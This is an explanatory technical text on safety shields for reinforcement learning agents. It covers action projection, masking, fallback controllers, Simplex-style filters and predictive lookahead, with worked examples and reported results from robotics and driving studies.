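The factor $\alpha$ represents the choice of action and $\beta$ the noise. If there is a wall at 1.5 metres, the robot must stay in front of it even when $\beta=1$, so $\alpha$ can be at most 0.4. If the agent chooses 1.8 metres per second, the action is corrected to 1.4.

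For a nonlinear system, the expression contains products and powers of the factors, so the method uses polynomial zonotopes. The robot avoids a box-shaped obstacle in the plane if it stays beyond at least one of the box's sides, so the optimisation needs a yes-or-no variable for each side. These variables make the problem a mixed-integer program, which is NP-hard in general, and solving times can grow very quickly with the number of obstacles. Kochdumper and colleagues reduce the computation by replacing the polynomial zonotopes with ordinary zonotopes and by merging similar constraints. Both simplifications keep the safety guarantee but rule out some safe actions.

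They tested the method on an F1TENTH, a 51-centimetre model racing car that senses obstacles with a laser scanner. They estimated the noise and measurement errors from recorded drives, using conformance checking to ensure the model covered everything in the recordings. The shield planned 2 seconds ahead, and the car's own processor solved each projection problem in 0.14 seconds on average. An agent trained without the shield on four similar maps crashed into an obstacle, but with the shield on, the car avoided it and reached the goal.

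The test shows that a small on-board computer can run the method in real time, though the car drives at no more than half a metre per second. The quality of the noise bounds is limited by the quality of the recorded drives. The agent trained without the shield, so the test doesn't show whether the car could have learned safely.

Kochdumper and colleagues also ran a trained agent in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. It collided in 10 of them without the shield and in none with it, and the number of scenarios in which it reached its goal rose from 1,907 to 1,925. The shield predicted every movement the other cars could make within the traffic rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover drivers who break them. Its predictions covered only the next 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 24 metres. The basic method guarantees safety only for that long, unless the designer adds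 a safe final state or a separate fallback planner.

In another test, they compared their projection shield, which solves for the nearest safe action, with the sampling method of Shao and colleagues on a simulated drone in 100 tunnels full of obstacles. Both shields changed the agent's action on 5,078 of 5,760 steps. The average change was 1.13 metres per second with projection and 1.22 with sampling. Projection therefore made corrections about 7 percent smaller, a modest gain for a much more complicated shield.

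### Masking

With discrete actions, a mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the others so that they again sum to one:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\in A_\varphi(s)}\pi(a'\mid s)} .$$

At $(5,2)$ on the dry road, suppose the policy brakes with probability 0.1, holds its speed with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.6. Acceleration is unsafe, so the mask removes it. The other two probabilities sum to 0.4, and dividing each by 0.4 gives 0.25 for braking and 0.75 for holding the speed. The probabilities would be the same if the shield instead redrew from the original policy until a safe action came up.

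To build the mask, the shield has to check every action in every state the agent reaches. Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the check can verify only one or two actions, the agent has too little to explore, though that is enough for replacement. The mask must also come from a valid safety function. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) uses the same formula with a mask the agent learns from experience, which reduces violations but doesn't rule them out.

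### Masks for continuous actions

Nobody can check infinitely many actions one at a time. Krasowski and colleagues proposed the first mask for continuous actions, which squeezes the whole range of actions into the safe range. For each component of the action,

$$\tilde a = \min A_\varphi + (a-\min A)\,\frac{\max A_\varphi-\min A_\varphi}{\max A-\min A} .$$

The method requires both sets to be boxes with the same centre, which can be very restrictive. Suppose a car's acceleration can range from $-1$ to 1, but only values from $-1$ to 0.5 are safe. The largest safe range centred on zero runs from $-0.5$ to 0.5. The mask then halves every action, so full braking becomes half braking even though full braking is safe. If the car has to brake at a rate of at least 0.2, no range centred on zero is safe.

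Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, replaced the box with any convex set, such as a zonotope. They developed three masks. The ray mask shrinks each action towards the centre $c$ of the safe set:

$$\tilde a = c + \frac{\lambda_\varphi(a)}{\lambda_A(a)}\,(a-c),$$

where $\lambda_\varphi(a)$ and $\lambda_A(a)$ are the distances from $c$ to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full action set, both in the direction of $a$. In the car example, $c=-0.25$. Full braking stays at $-1$, and full acceleration becomes 0.5. A proposal of 0.5, which was already safe, becomes 0.2, because the mask has to make room for the stronger accelerations above it.

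The generator mask works when the safe set is a zonotope with centre $c$ and generator matrix $G$. The agent picks the factors $\beta$, each between $-1$ and 1, and the system executes $c+G\beta$, which is always in the set. Like the discrete mask, the distributional mask cuts off the unsafe part of the probability distribution and rescales the rest. There is no simple formula for drawing an action from the rescaled distribution, so the program has to run a random walk inside the safe set.

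Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with random replacement and with an unprotected agent, training each configuration ten times with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In the first task, an agent had to get past a round obstacle to a goal. The average return after training was 18.6 with the generator mask, $-13.7$ with the distributional mask, $-20.5$ with the ray mask, $-60.2$ with replacement and $-71.0$ for the unprotected agent. Part of the gap may come from running the trained agents without the randomness their actions had in training. The replacement agent often reached the goal during training, but never did in ten plotted runs without that randomness.

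On two simulated drones, the masks and replacement performed about equally. The agent for the first drone controlled the thrust of each of its two rotors. The sum of the thrusts lifts the drone and their difference tilts it, so the safe combinations form a slanted set that a box fits poorly. When Stolz and colleagues restricted the safe set to a box, they often found no solution.

They suggest that masking outperforms replacement when the safe set is not too small, since the safe set covered 70 percent of the action space on average in the obstacle task but only 28 and 25 percent in the two drone tasks. The result on their fourth task is evidence that size is not the whole explanation. A simulated two-legged walker had to stay within a power limit that ruled out more than 92 percent of its actions, yet the ray mask scored 1,942 and replacement scored 235. The power limit was the same in every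 state, though, which may have made masking easier.

Masking also makes training longer. Training on the two-rotor drone took about 1.0 hours without protection, 2.5 with the generator mask, 3.1 with the ray mask and 4.1 with the distributional mask. Replacement took 2.8 hours, because random sampling also requires the safe set. On the walker, which has six action components, training would have taken about 60 hours with the distributional mask, compared with 21 minutes without protection.

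### Masking a robot arm

Beaudin and colleagues adapted the ray mask to robot arms, where computing an exact safe set is usually intractable. Their system draws 1,024 random arm positions close to the current one and uses a simulator to test each for collisions. It cuts off the colliding positions with planes and repeats this up to 12 times, until a statistical test indicates that few collisions remain. The mask then shortens the arm's proposed movement without changing its direction. If the test doesn't pass in time, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the middle of the region found so far.

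This gives a probabilistic guarantee. With the chosen settings, the chance that more than 2 percent of the region's volume is in collision is at most 0.5 percent. To apply this to the arm's actual movements, Beaudin and colleagues assume that the policy picks actions uniformly from the region, which they consider reasonable because it picks only one action from each region. But even a single pick can be biased, because a policy that pushes towards an obstacle will often choose an action near the region's edge, where undetected collisions seem most likely. The system does place extra samples around the intended movement, which should help.

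They tested it on policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations, and added the mask only after training. In 200 simulated episodes, an arm had to move a can between cluttered bins:

| | Success | Time steps in collision | Steps with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 73.3% | 31.3% | – |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 22.5% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 54.2% |

RAIL is an earlier shield that runs a reachability analysis on a simplified model of the arm. X-Safe changed actions more than twice as often as RAIL, since a ray mask also shortens safe movements near an obstacle, but the arm succeeded more often with X-Safe. Although the fallback acted on only about 4 percent of steps, success fell from 66 to 44 percent when Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with one that simply stops the arm, because the arm got stuck next to obstacles.

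On a physical arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the unprotected policy hit something in all 25 runs and completed the task in 52 percent of them. With X-Safe, the arm had no collisions in 25 runs and completed the task in 44 percent, only two fewer runs. Successful runs took an average of 97 seconds with X-Safe and 54 without it. The result is encouraging, but with only 25 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in nine, at 95 percent confidence.

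### Choosing between them

The three corrections differ in how much the shield has to know and in what they do to the policy. For the car at $(5,2)$, with the same policy as before and braking as the fallback, the probabilities of the executed actions are:

| Correction | What the shield needs | Brake | Hold speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the fallback | One safe action | 0.70 | 0.30 |
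| Replacement at random | A way to sample safe actions | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Projection | A constraint it can optimise over | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Masking | The set of safe actions | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Only masking preserves the agent's three-to-one preference for holding the speed. The fallback turns a policy that rarely brakes into one that mostly brakes. Random replacement spreads the probability of unsafe actions evenly over the safe ones, which encourages exploration but makes it harder for the agent to use what it has learned. Projection moves all of that probability to the nearest safe action. With continuous actions, it concentrates on the edge of the safe set, so the agent explores the edge far more than the interior.

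A fallback controller also takes the least computation, because the amount doesn't depend on the number of actions. For a discrete mask, computation grows in proportion to that number. Projection is manageable as long as the problem is a quadratic program. For continuous masks and random replacement, finding the safe set usually takes the most computation.

In 2023, Krasowski and colleagues recommended masking for discrete actions because it is easy to implement and performs well. They knew of no general and efficient mask for continuous actions. For these they favoured replacement, either by a fallback controller with a penalty for unsafe proposals or by random sampling where that is easy. They advised against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. This advice rests mainly on their own experiments with a pendulum and a simulated drone.

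The ray and generator masks have since made masking practical for continuous actions, provided the designer can compute a convex safe set quickly enough. The evidence comes from closely connected researchers, since Krasowski is an author of the survey and of both papers on continuous masks. The convexity requirement is also still restrictive. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side but can't drive straight on, its safe steering angles form two separate ranges. A convex mask has to exclude one of them, whereas mixed-integer projection can keep both.

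## Fallback controllers and when they take over

The fallback controller acts when a shield can't find another correction, and in the simplest shields it supplies every correction. In each state of its domain, it must offer a safe action that keeps the system in the domain. It doesn't have to make progress on the task, so a train's fallback can brake every time, even if the train then never reaches its destination.

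Kim and colleagues divide the job into two parts. Once the system is in the terminal set $M$, the fallback must keep it there forever. From states around $M$, it must bring the system into $M$ within a time $T$ without breaking the safety rule on the way. The states from which this works form the recoverable set,

$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \{\, s_0 \in S_s : s_t \in S_s \text{ for all } t \le T \text{ and } s_T \in M \text{ under the fallback} \,\}.$$

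With $T=0$, this is just $M$. A longer horizon enlarges the set, but only until the fallback's own ability becomes the limit.

The agent's freedom depends on what the fallback controller can do. Suppose a train has 230 metres of track left. A fallback that brakes at 1 metre per second squared can stop it from any speed up to 21.4 metres per second. A fallback that brakes half as hard, perhaps for the passengers' comfort, can stop it only from speeds up to 15.2 metres per second. A shield that relies on the gentler fallback would therefore prevent the train from reaching 18 metres per second at that point, even though its brakes could stop it in time.

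*Policy Library CBF* tries to relax this limit by checking several emergency manoeuvres instead of one. The paper reports fewer failures in simulation than with a single fallback, and its method also ran on a physical rover among pedestrians. But a fallback is useful only if it is more trustworthy than the policy it replaces, and every added manoeuvre is another controller that somebody has to get right.

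### Simplex and the safety filter

Engineers paired trusted controllers with untrusted ones before shielding was introduced. *Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) described the Simplex architecture, which uses this pairing. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, summarises it as switching between a high-assurance controller for safety and a high-performance one for its additional features.

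A company can run a fast but unproven sorting program, check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, and use a slow but proven program if the check fails. This approach is harder with a physical system because a crash can't be undone, so the trusted controller has to take over while it can still recover. Yang, Islam and colleagues therefore look for a "recoverable region", in which the trusted controller is guaranteed to keep the system safe. They find it with barrier certificates, functions that prove the system cannot cross a given boundary.

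Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, extended this into a common framework for methods that look quite different, including Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, barrier functions and predictive control. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses a definition of this kind with three parts:

- a fallback policy, which gives an action for every situation;
- a monitor, which assigns a number to each situation and proposed action, such as the margin that would remain before a violation;
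- an intervention scheme, which turns the proposed action into the one the system executes.

Simplex uses a switch as its intervention scheme, but projection can use the same monitor. If the monitor is valid and the system starts in a certified state, the filter keeps the system safe with any task policy, by the same induction as before. The policy can even be a human. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) presents a filter that assists people in motor racing.

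In this framework, the assumptions behind the proof are called the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions under which the monitor is valid, including the dynamics, the limits on disturbances and the perception system. Outside that domain, the fallback may still help, but no theorem guarantees it.

### Where fallbacks come from

For ground vehicles and robot arms, the usual fallback is to stop. Even this can take some thought. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, control a simulated robot that can turn and can push itself forwards or backwards along its heading. If the robot is drifting sideways, pushing along the heading won't stop it. At each step, their fallback chooses the thrust and turning rate to reduce the speed as much as possible,

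$$\max_{u_1,u_2}\ \big(\|v\|^2 - \|v+\Delta t\,\dot v\|^2\big),$$

where $v$ is the velocity, $u_1$ the thrust expressed as an acceleration, $u_2$ the turning rate and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. The solution is a formula that the robot can evaluate immediately. It uses thrust to cancel the part of the velocity along the heading, and turns the robot towards its direction of travel so that it can cancel the rest on later steps. Both commands are then cut off at the robot's limits.

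Other fallbacks are produced by computing the safe set. Solving a safety game gives at least one permitted action for every winning state, and any rule that picks a permitted action is a fallback. The optimal avoidance controller from HJI reachability keeps the system safe from the largest possible set of states, because it achieves the best worst-case safety margin from every state.

A predictive shield can use the rest of its last verified plan as a fallback. The plan takes little memory and already fits the current surroundings, but it covers only the situation for which the shield computed it.

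A proof in differential dynamic logic also contains a fallback, which for the train is braking. Feng and colleagues consider a version in which the train doesn't follow commands exactly. A command $u$ produces the acceleration $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $\theta$ is at least $\underline{\theta}$ and $\varphi$ is at most $\bar\varphi$, the fallback can count on a braking rate of

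$$\underline{\theta}B - \bar\varphi .$$

With $B=1$, $\underline\theta = 0.8$ and $\bar\varphi = 0.1$, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.7, and stopping from 20 metres per second takes up to 286 metres instead of 200. Tighter bounds on $\theta$ and $\varphi$ give the agent more room to act, but the fallback still only brakes.

### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) presents a shield for robots that encounter new surroundings after training. Computing a safe set in advance for every arrangement of walls and trees would be infeasible, so the shield checks only the robot's current state. The method assumes known, deterministic dynamics and sensors that locate all obstacles correctly.

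At each step, the shield runs a short simulation:

1. It simulates the policy's action for one step.
2. If the resulting state is in the terminal set, the shield approves the action. If the state breaks the safety rule, the shield refuses it.
3. Otherwise, it simulates one step of the fallback and repeats the test in step 2.
4. If the simulation has not reached the terminal set after $N$ rounds, the shield refuses the action.

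When the shield refuses an action, the robot executes the fallback's action for its current state. This is safe because the robot must start in the terminal set and the shield keeps it in states from which the fallback works. The shield can also stop a slow simulation early and refuse the action, which reduces performance somewhat but keeps the robot safe.

For the car at $(5,2)$ on a dry road, with braking as the fallback, this shield and the predictive filter both block acceleration and allow the car to hold its speed. But after blocking acceleration, the shield makes the car brake, whereas the filter would hold the speed.

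Bastani builds the fallback from two policies. A recovery policy drives the robot towards a state where it can rest, and an equilibrium policy then keeps it there. For a running robot, the recovery policy would stop it, and the equilibrium policy would keep it standing.

Only the equilibrium policy needs a proof, because it has to keep the robot safe indefinitely. The recovery policy can be a neural network, because the shield tests it by simulation each time it relies on that policy. If the network performs poorly, more simulations fail and the shield allows fewer of the agent's actions, but the robot stays safe. Being able to use a neural network helps with walking robots because, although a good recovery policy is easy to design by hand for a car, it is hard to design for them.

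The equilibrium policy is also harder to design when the resting state is unstable, as with a pole balanced upright on a cart, which falls at the slightest push. Bastani uses a linear quadratic regulator, a standard feedback rule that is optimal for a linear approximation of the system. Its associated function $J(s) = s^\top P s$ measures how far the state $s$ is from equilibrium. The terminal set is a region $\{s : J(s) \le \varepsilon\}$ that contains only safe states and in which $J$ never increases under the regulator, so a system that starts inside stays inside. Bastani uses an optimisation program to find a large $\varepsilon$ for which both conditions provably hold.

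This proof requires polynomial equations of motion, and the cart-pole's are not polynomial. Bastani replaced them with a polynomial approximation and acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee then no longer holds, though he considers the approximation very accurate.

In his experiment, the cart had to travel to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) of upright. He trained the task policy and the recovery policy on runs of 200 steps and let the shield simulate up to 100 steps of recovery. For comparison, he tested the task policy alone and a shield without a recovery policy, averaging over 100 runs.

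In runs of 200 steps, all three controllers always kept the pole within its limit. The cart travelled furthest without a shield, less far with the full shield, and least far with the shield that had no recovery policy. That shield could allow only actions that kept the cart inside the small terminal region, which shows how much a weak fallback restricts the agent.

Bastani then extended the runs to 1,000 steps. The task policy alone still covered a good distance, but the pole was outside its limit almost all the time. With either shield, the pole stayed within its limit throughout. Longer runs are a milder change from the training conditions than new obstacles, but they were enough to make a policy that had looked perfectly safe fail. The experiment doesn't include the crowded surroundings that motivated the method. Bastani also used the shield only after training, in a simulator whose dynamics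 matched the shield's model. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random dynamics.

### A robot arm that can always stop

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a simulated six-joint robot arm next to a person working at the same table. Their shield guarantees that the arm stops completely before the person could touch it.

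The agent chooses a new target position for the joints about every 200 milliseconds, but the shield runs every 4 milliseconds. While the arm carries out one verified step, the shield plans the next step towards the agent's target, followed by a manoeuvre that stops the arm. It then computes all the space that the arm and the person could each occupy until the arm is at rest. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm takes the planned step. Otherwise, it starts the stopping manoeuvre that the shield verified one step earlier. Because the arm starts at rest and takes only verified steps, it always has a verified way to stop.

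The computation assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from an industrial safety standard, and that a tracking system measures the person's position within a known error. The basic version also assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly. The computation represents the arm and the person as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) because a computer can quickly check these for overlap. A check took 0.5 milliseconds on average.

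The stopping manoeuvre follows the planned path but brakes much harder than the arm normally would. Its acceleration limit is 10 radians per second squared instead of 2, and it can build up acceleration faster. A joint at its top speed of 2 radians per second therefore needs about 0.23 seconds to stop, compared with 1.13 seconds under the normal limits. A person can move about 45 centimetres in 0.23 seconds and 2.3 metres in 1.13 seconds, so under the normal limits the shield would have to stop the arm whenever somebody came within a couple of metres.

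Thumm and Althoff ran two experiments, using recorded movements of a person who walks to the table and works with a wrench. In the experiment with random targets, the unshielded agent had a dangerous collision in about 20 percent of episodes, while the shielded agent had none. Both agents reached the target about 65 percent of the time by the end of training, though the unshielded agent learned slightly faster. About 25 percent of the shielded agent's episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the target.

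In the other experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to a target that was always reachable. The unshielded agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later. Only the shielded agent learned to get around the person. A likely reason is that a collision ended the episode, so the unshielded agent rarely experienced what lay beyond the person, whereas the shielded arm could stop, wait and carry on.

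The experiments used one recorded movement, with small random changes in its position and timing, so they provide only limited evidence about task performance with other people. The guarantee doesn't depend on the recording, because the shield accounts for every human movement within the speed limit. The recorded person also couldn't react to the arm, whereas a real person would.

### Giving control back

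A shield needs a rule for ending an intervention as well as starting one. Bastani's robot returns to the learned policy as soon as a proposed action passes the check, even if it hasn't finished stopping. Thumm and Althoff's shield keeps planning while the arm slows down, and lets the arm resume moving as soon as a new motion towards the agent's target passes the check. Both rules are safe because they use the same check as before the intervention.

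Returning control to the policy immediately can cause frequent switching. Suppose the car is at $(5,2)$ and its policy always accelerates. The shield makes it brake to $(4,1)$. Accelerating from there is safe, so the policy regains control and accelerates to $(2,2)$. The fallback then brakes twice, to $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, after which the policy accelerates to $(0,1)$ and the fallback brakes to $(0,0)$. The car never hits the wall, but it repeatedly speeds up and slows down on the way.

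Jin and colleagues attribute such oscillations to the principle of minimum interference, under which a shield intervenes only when the policy is about to take an unsafe action. A shield could instead keep the fallback in control until the car has stopped or regained extra distance. This reduces switching but keeps the fallback in control for longer, and the system makes little or no progress during that time.

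The takeover must also happen early enough to allow for delays. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that safe switching requires enough lead time for sensing and for the switch itself. If the train is moving at 20 metres per second and its brakes respond half a second late, it travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow down. A shield that ignores this delay will take over too late, even if its braking-distance formula is correct.

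A fallback that brakes hard lets the agent act more freely, but Thumm and colleagues warn that sudden braking and high torques can be uncomfortable for people and strain the hardware, and that the robot may need a long time to recover from a full stop. In their experiments with a robot arm and a person, the fallback intervened on up to 7.5 percent of steps at the beginning of training and about 2.5 percent after it. The later rate would mean about ten interventions in a full-length episode of 400 steps.

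Blending the two controllers can soften an intervention. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* describes a filter that tracks how much room would be left if the vehicle started braking now. When this margin falls below a threshold, the filter mixes the policy's command with a braking command in a fixed ratio. A fixed mixture can't guarantee safety by itself. If the train's policy accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and the fallback brakes at the same rate, an equal mixture gives zero acceleration, and the train keeps its speed until it reaches the stopping point. The fallback must still take over completely at some moment.

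Switching can also end in a deadlock. In the car example, the policy keeps proposing to accelerate at $(0,0)$, the shield keeps blocking it, and the car stays there forever. This is a success if the goal is to park at the wall, but if the car needs to get past the wall, it never reaches its destination. Jin and colleagues point out that a shielded robot can get stuck this way and never complete its task, and the same thing happened to Beaudin and colleagues' arm when they replaced its fallback with one that stopped the arm. A policy with some randomness may eventually propose a different action, but a deterministic one will keep proposing the same unsafe action as long as its observation stays the same. The methods in the next section try to avoid this by choosing a better safe action earlier.

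### When standing still is not safe

Stopping is a good fallback only if a stationary system stays safe. A quadrotor that stops its rotors falls, so its resting state is hovering, which it can maintain only until its battery runs out. A walking robot can't freeze mid-stride. Bastani's framework covers such cases by allowing the resting state to be any safe equilibrium that a controller can hold. A fixed-wing aircraft has no such equilibrium because it has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its terminal set must contain a motion, such as circling above the terrain.

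Sometimes the safety rule makes stopping unsafe. Thumm and colleagues tested their shield on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI. In one, a robot must press the correct button out of several while avoiding moving obstacles, and touching a wrong button is a violation. Once the robot has pressed the correct button, that button can instantly become a wrong one, so a robot that has stopped on it breaks the rule without moving.

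Braking can't prevent a violation when a rule changes and the robot's current position becomes forbidden. Thumm and colleagues left the buttons out of the shield's safety rule, and the shielded agents had no collisions but still pressed wrong buttons. They recommend handling such rules with soft constraints when a violation isn't dangerous, which is sensible for a button in a game. If a violation were dangerous, the robot would need a warning before the change so that it could leave in time.

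### Passive and legal safety

Even a robot that has stopped can be part of a collision. In Thumm and Althoff's experiment with random targets, about 10 percent of the shielded agent's episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. They call these "safe collisions" and don't count them as violations. In the logical notation from earlier, their rule is

$$\mathrm{G}(\text{contact} \rightarrow \text{arm at rest}),$$

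which is weaker than $\mathrm{G}(\neg\,\text{contact})$, a rule against all contact.

Passive safety requires a robot arm to be stationary whenever it touches a person. Preventing all contact would be impossible to guarantee, because the arm is fixed to the table and a person can always walk into it. Passive safety is reasonable for a robot arm, since bumping into a stationary one is usually no worse than bumping into a shelf. It is less reasonable if the arm is holding a knife or a hot soldering iron, which can still injure someone after the arm stops.

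Legal safety is the corresponding idea in traffic. The shield must prevent every collision that could occur while other road users obey the rules. If another driver runs a red light and hits the car, the collision doesn't count as a failure of the shield. Krasowski and colleagues cite existing proofs of legal safety for autonomous driving.

The same fallback can meet one standard and fail the other. A car that brakes to a halt in the middle of a motorway is passively safe, because it is stationary when the next car hits it. Whether it is legally safe depends on the traffic rules in the specification. If these forbid stopping on the motorway without good reason, braking is not enough, and the fallback might have to change lanes and reach the hard shoulder. That requires checking the traffic in the other lanes, which makes the fallback much harder to verify.

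## Choosing a better safe action by looking ahead

A fallback that only stops can leave a robot in front of an obstacle forever. Replacing the unsafe action with a random safe one is also a poor solution, because neither method takes the task into account. If a crate stands between a robot and its goal, stopping, turning back and driving around the crate may all be safe, but only driving around it gets the robot to its goal.

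The improvement that takes the least computation is to choose the safe action that the agent ranks highest. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a Q-learning agent can read this action directly from its Q-values. The ranked lists of actions that Alshiekh and colleagues used work similarly.

Choosing the safe action with the highest Q-value can fail because a Q-value estimates the return if the agent is free to follow its usual policy afterwards. Suppose a long wall is built across a robot's route after training. The shield blocks the move to the right, so the robot takes its second choice and moves up one cell. The wall blocks the way right there too, and the old Q-values now rank moving back down highest among the safe actions, because the route to the goal used to be shorter from there. The robot can move up and down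 indefinitely. To avoid this loop, it has to consider what the shield will do on later steps.

### Simulating the shield before acting

Jin and colleagues do this for Dyna-Q, an extension of Q-learning in which the agent also updates its Q-table between real steps, using steps simulated by its planning model.

The agent trains in one world and then must act in a changed one. The shield's safety-relevant model describes the new world, including any new walls, but the planning model and the Q-table still describe the old one. Retraining would correct them but could take many episodes, so the agent instead simulates a little retraining around its current position.

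The amount of lookahead depends on a horizon $N$. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the policy that always picks the highest-valued action and uses the safety-relevant model to predict every state this policy could reach on the next step and the $N$ steps after it. If all these states lie in the safety controller's domain for their time step, the agent executes the policy's action.
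2. Otherwise, it copies the Q-values of all states within $N+1$ steps into a temporary table $Q_W$.
3. It repeatedly picks a random nearby state and an action there. If the action is unsafe, the simulated shield replaces it with the fallback's action. The planning model predicts the result, and the algorithm updates the entry in $Q_W$ for the action originally picked.
4. The agent chooses an action from $Q_W$, usually the one with the highest value. The real shield checks this action and replaces it if necessary.

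Because step 3 updates the entry for the original action, an unsafe action gets the value of what the shield would do instead. Suppose the robot is next to the new wall and the Q-table gives moving right a value of 40 and moving up a value of 38. The fallback stops the robot, each step costs 1 point, the discount factor is 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.1. In the simulation, trying to move right leaves the robot where it is, so the new estimate is

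$$40 + 0.1\,\big(-1 + 0.99 \cdot 40 - 40\big) = 39.86 .$$

After 15 such updates, the value of moving right falls below 38 and the robot prefers to move up. With a longer horizon, the simulation also lowers the values of moves into the wall from nearby cells, so the robot can learn that it has to go around it.

The algorithm makes a fresh copy of the Q-table each time it needs one, and the agent writes its corrections into the copy. If the obstacle is a gate that later opens, the shield then permits the old route, and the original table still contains the right values for it. If the agent wrote its corrections into the original table, the algorithm would amount to ordinary Dyna-Q, which performs poorly when an unsafe move becomes safe.

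The method probably handles new obstacles better than new openings. The agent finds out about a new wall from the simulated shield, but if somebody removes an old wall, the planning model may still predict a collision there. The agent then has no reason to try the new route, even though the shield would allow it.

### Tests on two changed grids

Jin and colleagues tested the method on grids of 6 by 6 and 7 by 7 cells. The agent received 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for a collision and 1 for each step. In the first world, new obstacles blocked the route that was best in training. In the second, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third step.

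Without a shield, the agent collided in both worlds. The table compares the other agents' results, averaged over several starting cells. A path ratio of 1 means the agent took the fewest possible steps, and ∞ means it never reached the goal.

| Method | Path ratio, new obstacles | Seconds per step | Path ratio, gate | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained Dyna-Q | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |
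| Shield that stops | ∞ | ∞ | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | ∞ | ∞ | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |

In the world with new obstacles, the agent with $N=0$ was still looping after 30 steps. With one more step of lookahead ($N=1$), it reached the goal. Increasing $N$ from 1 to 2 shortened the path by about 1.5 percent but increased the time per step by about 53 percent.

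The shield that stops did best in the world with the gate, because the robot waited and the gate soon opened. Jin and colleagues call this result incidental. If the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would be faster, and if it never opened, the robot would wait forever. The retrained agent did worst because it had learned to take the long way round. In the plotted run it needed 13 steps, four more than the predictive shield with $N=1$.

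The times seem long for such small grids, but even the retrained agent took about 0.7 seconds per step without lookahead, so much of the measured time may not come from the shield. The experiment shows that a short horizon can be enough in two simple worlds. The robot would probably need a much longer horizon in a maze with long dead ends.

### Safety is proved, but optimality is conditional

Jin and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the safety rule if it starts in the safety controller's domain. Their one-line proof relies on the real shield checking every action just before the agent executes it. The agent therefore stays safe even if a wrong planning model, an outdated Q-table or a random exploratory action slows it down.

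Jin and colleagues also argue that $Q_W$ converges to the best possible Q-values for an agent with this shield if the planning model is complete, the world is static, and the learning parameters suit the problem. The horizon must also be so long that looking one step further would add no new states. Under these conditions, the simulation amounts to full retraining in the new world, so the result has little bearing on the short horizons that make the method practical. The agent also has to stop exploring to follow the shortest path. They prefer to keep some randomness because it eventually gets the robot out of loops, and they attribute the slightly long paths in the table to it.

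The world has to be static because the simulated shield applies the current safety rule to future states. If a gate is closed now, the simulated shield treats it as closed throughout the simulation. This makes the agent start a detour that it may later abandon, but the real shield keeps the agent safe.

Freely moving obstacles are harder. If an obstacle can move one cell up, down, left or right in each step, or stay where it is, the number of cells it could occupy after $n$ steps is

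$$1 + 4(1+2+\dots+n) = 2n^2+2n+1 .$$

That gives 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. A longer horizon helps the robot plan around walls, but with moving obstacles it can make almost every plan look unsafe.

### Changing the action before the fallback has to

Thumm and colleagues look ahead for a different reason, to reduce the number of emergency stops. They change the agent's action early if it might trigger one.

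Thumm and Althoff's shield checks only one short piece of the movement at a time, about 50 times during each of the agent's actions. An action can therefore pass the first few checks and still trigger an emergency stop halfway through. The proactive methods also apply the same test before the movement begins, to the whole action followed by a stop. If the action fails, they look for another one.

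Proactive replacement draws random actions and executes the first that passes. Proactive projection keeps closer to what the agent intended. It draws a straight line from the robot's current position $p_0$ to the position $p_V$ where the intended movement and the stop would end,

$$g(\alpha) = p_0 + \alpha\,(p_V-p_0),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

and looks for the largest $\alpha$ for which the line up to that point is free of obstacles. The method first enlarges the obstacles by the robot's radius. If the robot is already inside an enlarged obstacle, its target becomes the nearest point outside.

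The robot's actual movement may not be clear even when the line is, so the method checks the new movement and shortens it if necessary. If neither method finds an acceptable action, the robot executes a neutral one, such as zero acceleration. The original shield keeps running and can still stop the robot, so a poor choice by the proactive method doesn't affect the safety guarantee.

Neither method uses the reward. Projection preserves part of the agent's intended action, but it usually just shortens the robot's movement along the same line instead of steering it around the obstacle, so the policy still has to learn the way around.

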